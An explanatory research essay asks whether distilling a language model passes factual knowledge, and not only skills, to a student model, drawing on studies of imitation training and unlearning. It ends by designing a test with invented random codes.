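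A 2023 finding seems to count against the transfer of facts. Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to write like ChatGPT, and human raters liked the results, but the models' factual knowledge improved little. In 2026, Ichinose and colleagues cited this finding as a reason to remove a teacher's pre-trained knowledge from the responses it writes for a student. Students trained on those responses got higher chat scores on WildBench than students trained on ordinary ones, for all nine teacher-student pairs, but that doesn't test whether ordinary responses transfer facts.

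The finding is weak evidence about subliminal learning, because ChatGPT and the smaller models started from different base models. Much of the missing knowledge came from ChatGPT's pre-training, so it wasn't in a delta that the student could partly copy. The students were also trained only on sampled text. Tang and Yang's experiments are a better guide because the teachers and students shared starting weights. These experiments suggest that the choice of penalty accounts for much of the difference between skills and facts. However, their results on real benchmarks resemble the older finding. On-policy distillation with the reverse penalty improved competition mathematics scores by 6.5 points but didn't improve recall of recent facts.

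### Knowledge already in the starting weights

A student that gives a correct answer after distillation may have had the knowledge before distillation. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, shows that a model can retain knowledge it doesn't display. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this on knowledge of Korean and on multiplication and division. After standard unlearning methods, models stopped showing these abilities but relearned them with a little more training. This suggests that the methods had suppressed the knowledge and left much of it in the weights.

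The researchers then distilled an unlearned model into a student with random starting weights. The student behaved like its teacher but relearned the missing ability much more slowly. They also tried a compromise, starting the student from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. The noise damages some of the hidden knowledge, and distillation repairs the abilities the teacher still shows.

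So the teacher's hidden knowledge mostly did not pass through its outputs to the fresh student. This result doesn't count against the partial-copy hypothesis, because the student didn't share the teacher's base, and because the knowledge was in the original model rather than in the unlearning delta, which suppressed it. A student that started from the original model would already know Korean, and copying the teacher's delta would make it worse at Korean.

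*Knowledge is Not Enough* found that a skill delta can help a model retrieve facts it already holds, so higher accuracy on real-world questions doesn't necessarily mean that new facts were transferred. Ruling this out requires testing with random facts invented after the base model was trained.

### What a direct test would need

Two teachers could learn the same invented names, each with a different set of random codes. Each teacher would then write lists of words, and its own student would learn from its probabilities, with all digits masked. If facts transfer, each student should give its own teacher's codes a higher log-probability than the other teacher's. Learning that answers should be short and numeric would raise the log-probability of both sets of codes equally, so it couldn't produce this difference.

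Short codes would make the test easier. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, adapters stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets but only 60% for eight-digit ones. The lists should also cover varied subjects, since Li and colleagues found that, in small networks, diverse random inputs passed on more of the teacher's skill than narrow ones.

Averaging over many codes would make even a slight transfer detectable. Suppose training shifts each correct code's lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 logits. Over 1,000 independent codes, the average shift has a standard error of about 0.06 logits, so a consistent gain of 0.2 logits would be clear. That gain is 2% of a 10-logit change, far below the 40% needed to change the answer in the earlier example.

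Relearning speed, the measure from the unlearning experiments, could serve as a second check. After training on the word lists, both students would train briefly on each teacher's codes separately. If each student learned its own teacher's codes faster than the other student did, some information about those particular codes must have passed from teacher to student.
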